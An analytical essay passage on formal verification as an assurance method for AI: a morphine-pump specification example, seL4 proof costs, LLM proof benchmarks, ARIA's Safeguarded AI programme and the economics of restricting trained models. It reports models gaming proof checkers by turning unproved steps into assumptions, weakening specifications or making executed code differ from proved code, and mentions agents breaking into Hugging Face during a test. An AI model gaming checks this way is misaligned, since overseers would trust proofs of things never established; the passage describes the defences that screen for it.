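The morphine pump is simple enough to work through by hand. In words, the specification is that the pump never gives more than 10 mg in any hour, however often the patient presses the button. In symbols, let M be the 10 mg maximum, h the amount the pump has given in the past hour, r the dose the patient requests and d(r, h) the dose the pump gives. The specification is then:

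for every r ≥ 0 and every h from 0 to M, d(r, h) ≥ 0 and h + d(r, h) ≤ M.

A model could meet this with one line of code that gives r if h + r ≤ M and nothing otherwise. The proof has two cases. If h + r ≤ M, the pump gives r, and the new total h + r is within the limit. Otherwise, the total stays at h, which was already within the limit. The checker accepts the proof, which covers every possible request.

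Now suppose the person who wrote the specification forgot to limit the total dose per hour and required only that each dose be at most M. The model writes a program that allows any single dose up to 10 mg and proves that the program meets this specification. The checker correctly accepts this proof too. But a patient who requests 10 mg six times in an hour gets 60 mg. The checker cannot catch the mistake because it only compares the program with the specification, and the mistake is in the specification.

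The first specification also has a gap, since it allows a pump that never gives any morphine. Such a pump can't cause an overdose, but it is useless to a patient in pain. A second requirement, that d(r, h) = r whenever h + r ≤ M, would rule it out.

### The cost of proofs written by hand

Formal verification has remained rare mainly because it takes so much human labour. The best-known example is seL4, the operating-system core that contained the attackers in the HACMS tests. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the original proof covers 7,500 of its 8,700 lines of C. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, implementation and new research.

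Slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian institute where the group worked, attribute 12 of those person-years to verifying the kernel and another 10 to building the formal framework. At 220 working days a year, each person verified fewer than three lines of code a day on average. NICTA estimated that repeating the verification would take 6 person-years, and that engineering such a kernel in the traditional way would take 4 to 6. It put the project's cost at $6 million, compared with $87 million for certification at a high level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard. Proof was therefore already competitive on cost for a small component that needed the strongest evidence, but not for ordinary software with millions of lines.

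### How much trained models can prove

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested nine language models on thousands of small tasks. Each model received a formal specification and had to return a program with a proof. If the checker rejected the answer, the model saw the error messages and tried again, usually up to five attempts in all. Most of the tasks have solutions of under 100 lines. The results varied greatly between three languages for verified programming:

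| Language | What makes it easier or harder | Best single model | Solved by at least one of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Uses idealised numbers and automates much of the proof | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | Also automates much of the proof, but has to deal with numbers as the processor stores them | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | The model has to choose the proof steps | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The difference between idealised and stored numbers can matter a lot. Suppose the pump records doses in tenths of a milligram, using a number type with a maximum of 255. It has given 6 mg (60 units) and receives a request for 20 mg (200 units). The sum is 260, but it wraps around and is stored as 4. Since 4 is below the limit of 100 units, the pump gives the full 20 mg. A proof about idealised numbers would miss this *overflow*, whereas in Verus the model would have to handle it. The lower success rate in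 Verus therefore partly reflects a stronger guarantee.

Progress has been fast. On an older benchmark, where models only had to complete proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for the best single model about a year later.

Real software is harder because its functions depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) presents 43 tasks built from real code repositories, 13 of them already in formal languages and 30 in Python. People reviewed all 2,705 specifications by hand. An agent has 90 minutes to write a repository's missing functions and prove every specification in Lean. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, completed 27 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 came next with eight, but it was often still writing proofs when time ran out, so these numbers may understate what longer runs could achieve.

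The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Its failures were concentrated in the harder repositories, where many specifications depended on a few shared facts that the agent never found. If the failures had occurred at random, the agent would have completed almost no repositories, because each has 63 specifications on average (0.873⁶³ is about 0.0002). Agents also sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify. This was legitimate because the specifications did not cover speed, but a customer might care about it.

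*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark based on seL4. This is a striking result for work that took people years, but the system was given theorems that those people had already chosen. On *Vero*, much of the difficulty for agents was deciding which intermediate facts to prove.

Models also sometimes try to get around the checker by marking an unproved step as an assumption, or by weakening the specification until any program satisfies it. Bursuc and colleagues screened for both tricks. Ye and colleagues copy only the agent's permitted edits into a fresh repository and reject any proof that relies on untrusted assumptions. They still use a language model to look for subtler tricks, in which the code that runs differs from the code that was proved correct. A regulator who wanted to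 avoid trusting a second trained model would need to ban the programming-language features that make such tricks possible.

### Checking the specification

AI can make proofs easier to produce without making specifications correct. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of the successful programs by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated ones. So about a quarter of these successes proved something other than what was intended. When a specification was weak, some models wrote a trivial program that satisfied it.

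Experts can miss such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that should return the elements two lists have in common. It required that every returned element be in both lists and that none appear twice. Expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, just as a pump that never gives morphine satisfies the first dose limit.

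An automated method exposed that mistake. It takes examples with known correct outputs, changes the outputs, and checks whether the specification rejects the changed versions. Suppose the pump has given 5 mg and the patient asks for 2 mg. The correct output is 2, but the first specification also accepts 0, so the person responsible learns that it is too weak. But the method depends on the examples. If each one contains only a single press of the button, the method won't reveal that someone forgot to account for the hour.

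Users can help supply better examples. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri worked on, generates several candidate programs and asks the user about inputs for which the programs give different results. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share who correctly judged AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that people can spot mistakes in concrete cases that they would miss in a formula.

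Writing a proof can also expose errors in the specification. The seL4 team found about 150 of them during verification, along with 160 bugs in the C code and about 150 in the design. Testing had found only 16 bugs. Some of the specification errors were presumably found because the specification disagreed with a design that people had worked out separately. If a model writes the program directly from the specification, the program will contain the same mistakes, so such disagreements are less likely. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which catches contradictory specifications but not consistent ones that describe the wrong behavior.

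Specifications are easiest to get right when a detailed written standard already exists. Lahiri reports that 3DGen, a system of AI agents, turned the published descriptions of 20 network data formats into formal specifications. A separate tool then generated provably correct programs for reading data in those formats. Attackers often break into computers through faults in this kind of program, so this work is useful for a high-stakes tier.

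### ARIA's change of plan

The main test of AI-written proofs is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the lead author of the paper on guaranteed safe AI, was its first director. His successor, Ammann, summarises the original 2024 plan in the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. The plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

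The plan had three parts: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA offered a single £18 million grant for machine learning, with applications due by 1 October 2025, but never awarded it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to the modelling and proof tools. Ammann says this will make the tools more ambitious and speed up their delivery.

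ARIA also dropped its planned second call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's home page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which made defences more urgent. Ammann also judged international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Eight projects now share £22 million, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes a further call, open since September 2026, in which a red team will attack each verified system.

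The benchmark results support Dalrymple's bet on general-purpose models, since the agents tested on *Vero* had no special training for it. But the change of plan makes the programme a narrower test. Specifications in computer security are unusually clear, such as that one program must not read another's memory. Success there would not show that the same tools can keep a power grid stable, because that depends on weather and demand as well as code. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to physical systems, but the programme ends in 2027.

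Ammann also accepts that as proofs multiply, trust "concentrates into the specs" and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore develops ways for people to write and audit those specs and assumptions. She considers it an open question how much the approach still depends on the models being aligned and reliable. A model's honesty does not matter when it writes a proof, because a proof checker verifies the result, but it does matter when the model helps a person decide what the specification should be.

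### Tasks without a specification and assumptions behind a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But an agent that logs in with a stolen password has valid credentials, so even a perfect proof would not keep it out.

Perception, language and judgement are much harder to specify, as the missing definition of a pedestrian shows. For a triage service, doctors might agree on a rule that anyone with crushing chest pain should call an ambulance, and a model could write a verified program that applies it. But the program would still have to work out that the rule covers a man who says it feels like an elephant is sitting on him. When doctors disagree about how long a patient can safely wait, there is no agreed rule to verify a program against.

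Even with a good specification, a proof applies only to the machine and surroundings that engineers have modelled. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues assume that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. Proofs also have to fit the hardware. Most Arm platforms had no verified version of seL4 until recently, though the share that did rose from 13% to 90% in a year, according to seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025). A keynote abstract in seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) adds that a system can remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proved.

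The dose limiter depends on similar assumptions. If its clock runs fast and counts an hour every 40 minutes, the pump can give 10 mg at noon and another 10 mg at 12:41, which is 20 mg within a real hour. If a nurse loads a stronger drug, 10 mg may be far too much. *On Controllability of AI (2020)* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof about an AI in the real world might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, but a hospital is more likely to have problems with bad clocks and wrong drugs.

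### Turning learned abilities into code

Verified software could do much more if engineers could turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is possible because neural networks owe their success to how well they learn, not to how they run afterwards. During training, a computer can calculate which small changes to the network's numbers would improve it, but it can't do this when searching through possible programs. Once training has found a good method, they argue, ordinary software could carry it out just as efficiently.

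Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to extract the method. A model could write down what it knows as code, much as physicists have written down how objects fall. Or a second AI could work out the method from the network's internals, an approach known as *mechanistic interpretability*. They worry that the first way may require AI as intelligent as people, in which case it could come too late to make such AI safe.

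There is little evidence for their claim. The CORELS rule list predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, so a short program can sometimes replace a more complicated one. But CORELS learned its list directly from data rather than extracting it from a neural network. Nobody appears to have turned a large model's ability to recognise images or write text into verified code. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a sensible first test, training a network on examples produced by a known program, such as one that sorts lists, and checking whether tools can recover the algorithm. Success would show that extraction works when a short algorithm exists, but there may be no short algorithm for a task like recognising a child in the rain.

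Extraction would not supply the missing specification either. If engineers turned a pedestrian detector into a million lines of code and proved that the code behaves exactly like the network, the code would miss the same pedestrians. To prove that it finds every pedestrian, they would need a definition of a pedestrian, and they trained a network because they lacked one. They might still prove narrower properties, such as that slightly darkening an image never makes the code miss a pedestrian it had detected.

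## Whether the division answers the competitiveness objection

According to the competitiveness objection, anyone who gives up deep learning for assurable designs will fall behind rivals who keep it. Supporters of the division can reply that a country needs to give it up only in a few fields. This reply has five premises:

1. High-stakes uses are a small part of AI's value.
2. Buyers in those fields already accept delay and cost for safety.
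3. Assurable designs can do the work there.
4. What trained models do elsewhere is tolerable.
5. Rivals who ignore the line will not gain a decisive advantage.

If all five hold, the division has little downside and gives rivals no advantage. The evidence is much stronger for some of the five than for others.

### The size of the sacrifice

Let s be the share of AI's total value that comes from restricted uses, and d the fraction of that share a country loses by doing without ordinary trained models in those uses. The country then loses s × d of the total value. If restricted uses make up 5% of the value and the country loses 40% of that, it loses 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of the total. This example and the other rows of the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured either number.

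| Rule | Restricted share (s) | Loss in that share (d) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurable designs only, in a few uses | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| The same uses, but with guarded trained models allowed | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Assurable designs only, in many more uses, such as medical advice and widely installed software | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Proof required for every leading general-purpose model | 60% | 90% | 54% |

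The size of s matters most in this model, because d cannot exceed 100% and so the loss cannot exceed s. Even a country that banned AI outright from the few uses in the first row would lose only 5%.

ARIA's plans for its Safeguarded AI programme are consistent with a small s. Ammann wants applications that could eventually bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, such as balancing the electricity grid or designing clinical trials. The UK's national income is about £3 trillion, so £500 million is less than 0.02% of it. This comparison is rough, because the benefit figure is a target rather than a measurement and there may be dozens of such applications.

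The New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* argues that safety-critical fields struggle to adopt machine learning, which suggests that these fields produce little of AI's value today but could produce much of it later. If so, the rule would sacrifice almost none of that value in its first years and more as trained models improved.

The model also treats each field as separate. Electricity makes up a small part of national income, but factories and hospitals stop without it, so worse control of the grid would cost the whole economy far more than it cost the electricity industry. However, s × d also leaves out the accidents that the rule prevents, and avoiding one blackout could make up for years of lost efficiency.

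### Fields that already pay for safety

Buyers of reactors and aircraft are used to paying for safety. According to Wasil and colleagues, the designer of a US reactor must show that core damage is likely to occur less than once in 10,000 years. That limit is a hundred times looser than the figure the Future of Life Institute cites for meltdowns, but a designer still needs years of analysis to show that a reactor meets it.

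These industries can operate under such rules partly because every seller in a market has to follow them. An aircraft maker does not lose an order to a rival that skipped certification, because no airline could fly the rival's aircraft. The Future of Life Institute's scheme would apply the same mechanism to AI by requiring approval from the authorities wherever a system can be used. A foreign developer would have to meet the standard to sell in a country with the rule, and a domestic developer would be at a disadvantage only in export markets without it.

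The US military has accepted some safety measures but not others. The defence department excluded Anthropic after the company insisted on limits to the use of its model. But DARPA, part of the same department, paid for the verified helicopter software described earlier. Military buyers seem willing to pay for assurance when it makes their equipment more dependable and they decide where to apply it.

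Legislators may be less patient than engineers. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI, even though they require much less than proof. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components, though these dates were still a proposal when the consultancy wrote. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it explained that the technical standards were late and that many member states had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules. It also presented the change as part of a package to cut costs for business.

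Safety components, which are closest to the high-stakes uses in this proposal, got the later date. The postponement shows how long it takes to write standards that companies can follow, and standards for assurable designs would have to be more exact. It does not show that hospitals or railways refuse to pay for safety.

### How much of the work assurable designs can do

The best argument Dalrymple and colleagues give for the competitiveness of guaranteed AI is that proof avoids some of the repeated costs of testing. A developer who relies on testing has to pay for new tests with every system and is constantly tempted to cut corners, whereas one who relies on proof can reuse the specifications and tools. Suppose thorough testing costs £6 million per system, while proof costs £50 million once and then £1 million per system. Both cost £60 million for ten systems, and proof costs less in total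 for any larger number.

These figures are invented, and the saving depends on how much the systems have in common. Ten railway signalling controllers might share most of a specification, but a signalling controller and a morphine pump would share almost nothing. Machine-written proofs are getting cheaper and would reduce the £1 million, but they would not reduce the work of agreeing on what to prove.

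Competitiveness also depends on whether a system can do the job, not just on its price. There seems to be no published estimate of how much valuable work people can formally check, which is what the forum critic asked. Supporters concede that chatbots are a poor fit, since nobody can specify safety for something as open-ended as natural language. They point instead to power grids, supply chains and parts of research and development, where the science is well understood. They add that the method of producing verified applications could be general even if each one is narrow.

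The critic's question is very damaging to any plan to make all AI assurable, but less so to the division, which needs assurable designs only for the restricted uses. If those designs can do a tenth of the restricted work and the country goes without AI for the rest, d is 90%, and with s at 5% the total loss is 4.5%. Going without AI would mostly mean carrying on as now, with people and conventional software running the plant.

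That is still a loss if rivals' plants improve, and the missing designs may not arrive soon. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues found few formal guarantees for any safety property of frontier systems. The New Lines Institute asks the US government to invest $1.5 billion over five years in *neuro-symbolic* AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic, for safety-critical uses. The size of that request suggests that the designs are not ready to buy. Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate helps with data in tables, but not with images or text.

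Assurable designs can already shut down reactors, enforce dose limits and handle some flight control. They cannot give a caller medical advice or drive through a city, so a rule that covers those uses would remove most of the benefit trained models could bring to them.

### Models left in the ordinary tier

A country also faces risks from the trained models it exempts from the requirement. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing a test, which no list of high-stakes uses would have covered. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

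Amodei presents this as a worry and gives no calculation to support it, but some people who work with the models share it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some of these employees want to stop training new ones. The article also reports that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, although experts said the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

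Staff beliefs are not measurements either, but they make it hard to argue that everything outside the high-stakes tier is tolerable just because its assigned use is ordinary. That claim is reasonable for a model that sorts photographs or an agent that engineers have securely contained, but doubtful for the most capable agents with open internet access. If regulators move those agents into the strict tier, s grows, and the country again faces the dilemma between use-based and capability-based tiers.

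Even if every agent stayed within its task, the harms that build up slowly across ordinary uses would remain.

### When the restricted use is the contest

Multiplying s by d assumes that a system 40% worse brings in 40% less value. That may be roughly right for a factory, but in a war or a race the weaker side can lose everything. Economists often model a contest by giving a side of strength a, against a rival of strength b, a chance of winning of

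aʳ / (aʳ + bʳ),

where r measures how much a lead matters. Two equal sides each have a 50% chance. If one loses 40% of its strength, its chance falls to 37.5% when r = 1, and to 11% when r = 4. Military AI might be only 1% of all AI's value, in which case s × d gives a loss of 0.4%. But the prize could be the country's independence, and the weaker side has given up between an eighth and two fifths of its value.

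The military disadvantage of requiring assurance depends on the weapon. A verified lock on the release of nuclear weapons hardly weakens its owner in battle, and the owner has good reason to want it because an accidental launch would invite retaliation. A country can therefore require assurance for such a lock whatever its rivals do. Automated target recognition is different because nobody has a formal definition of a tank or an ambulance that a guard could check. An army that waited for a proof would fight at a disadvantage against an enemy that used target recognition without one, though waiting may still be the right moral choice.

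In cyber operations, attackers can tolerate failure much better than defenders. An attacker whose program breaks into one network in ten loses little on the other nine, so proving that the program works brings almost no benefit. A rule that required assurable designs for attack would put d near 100% for any country that obeyed it. Attackers do have some reason to limit where their programs spread. NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released against Ukraine in 2017, also hit companies in Russia. For defenders, assurance is an advantage in itself, because a proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw protects it against every attacker who relies on that kind of flaw.

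Automated AI research is a still harder case because losses there can compound. Suppose a rival's AI doubles in strength every year, while the AI of a country that restricts research doubles only 0.6 times a year. If they start equal, the country's AI will be 2^(−0.4t) times as strong as its rival's after t years, or 76% as strong after one year, 44% after three and 25% after five. Amodei believes that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. No assurable design can do that work, so a rule that reserved AI research for such designs would stop automated research. A rule that let trained models do the research behind a verified barrier, as in the offline datacentre that Buhl and colleagues imagined, would slow it much less.

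### How far ahead a rival could get

The compounding example assumes that the slower country learns nothing from the faster one, but in practice laggards copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, reuse methods that have already worked, read blog posts and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy and probably slow down too.

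The article concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or research methods would give up a sizeable part of the US lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step in capability takes many times more computing power than the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a company that gives up half its computing power falls behind by only about 0.3 of a step, since log 2 / log 10 ≈ 0.3. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also thinks that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

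These arguments support a slowdown of months. They support much less strongly a rule that keeps the leading models off the market until somebody can prove that people control them, because nobody knows how many years that would take. If a rival were seven months behind and developed at half speed because it had nothing new to copy, it would still take only 14 months to catch up with a country that had stopped completely.

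The Future of Life Institute, which proposes a rule of this kind, argues that an uncontrollable AI with all three of the scheme's strong properties would threaten the country that built it more than any adversary could, so any advantage from building it first would be very short-lived. The Institute expects that once governments recognised the danger, they would impose standards at home and work together to stop others. It also argues that controllable tools can deliver almost all the benefits people expect from more dangerous systems, and it cites human cloning and biological weapons as technologies that the world has successfully banned.

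The Institute's answer is a good one for a government that agrees with it about the risk. Suppose a country that builds such an AI gains 1 unit if it keeps control and loses 10 if it does not. If q is the probability of losing control, the country expects to gain when 1 − q > 10q, or when q is below about 9%. A government that puts q at 20% would not build the AI, while one that puts it at 5% would, and nobody can show either government that it is wrong. The ban on biological weapons is also a less reassuring precedent than it sounds, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The Institute's answer does not cover narrower systems. A program that can only break into foreign power stations may pose little danger to its owner, who could keep the advantage for a long time.

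Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs would make agreements easier. Nuclear treaties succeeded partly because each side could verify what the other was doing, and a proof that anyone can check requires little trust. But as Ammann points out, a country that receives such a proof also needs to know that the proof applies to the system actually in use. Even then, the country learns nothing about systems the other country has hidden.

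Ammann's programme no longer relies on such an agreement, because she thinks "timely international consensus" on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA has turned to making society more resilient. Her judgement carries some weight, since the programme originally set out to build that consensus, but she gives little evidence for her judgement in the thesis.

### Pledges and pauses in 2026

Competition has also affected what AI companies promise. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. If every company followed this rule in a close race, none would pause, because none would have a significant lead.

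Many of the people building AI models want relief from this competitive pressure. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September, after Amodei published his essay, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

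OpenAI also temporarily stopped training and evaluating its most capable models that month. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying that this came at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI added that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

Since then, companies have made further promises and released new models, but no laws have passed. By late November, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed the main training run of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* (2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and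 that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company trained a new model every 180 days, and each wait delayed the next model by its full length, 14 days would add about 8% to the cycle, and the legally required wait would add between a third and a half. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using the older model.

Anthropic's delay is limited, too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues, although Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January.

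On the same day, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that the company argued common standards would stop careful developers from losing out to careless ones. OpenAI is therefore using the concern behind the competitiveness objection to argue for regulation.

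Governments have not yet acted on Amodei's plan. Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks after his first essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September was voluntary. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and small ones cannot. The same complaint would apply to certifying assurable designs. A £5 million assessment would cost 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns £10 billion a year, but half for one that earns £10 million. Still, a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would not need to delay its own leading model, though Anthropic could easily afford such a delay, having just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market.

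The companies have given up weeks or months of progress, but none has offered to give up trained models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The events of 2026 suggest that developers will accept a short delay alone and would accept a longer one if their rivals had to as well, but they don't suggest that anyone would wait for a proof.

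### Narrow rules, wide rules and combined designs

The reply to the competitiveness objection mostly succeeds for a narrow use-based rule. Reactor protection, railway signalling and the locks on nuclear weapons are probably a small part of AI's value, and their operators already pay for assurance. A rival that skipped assurance there would mainly endanger itself. A country can therefore adopt such a rule alone. The country would have to exempt target recognition and cyber attack, or accept a military disadvantage in them, and it would need another policy for capable agents in ordinary uses.

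The reply fails for a wide capability-based rule that demands formal proof. Such a rule covers the models companies compete over most, and because no developer can yet supply the proof, it would amount to a ban that could easily outlast any lead. It could work only if the other countries with advanced AI adopted it too. A government might still want the rule if it thought the chance of losing control of AI was high enough, but it would be accepting the risk of falling behind and should tell its citizens so. OpenAI's proposal is a milder capability-based rule. Its first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can monitor the model, so it would burden developers less than a demand for proof but also provide much less assurance.

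Guards and verified software do better than either rule in the fields where they work. With a guard, d might be nearer 10% than 40%. Verified software can even make a country more competitive. A country that uses trained models to help replace the vulnerable code in its power stations and banks becomes harder to attack, whether or not its rivals agree to anything. ARIA is now betting on roughly this approach. But neither method can check whether an AI researcher's ideas are safe to build, so neither removes the pressure to race in AI research.
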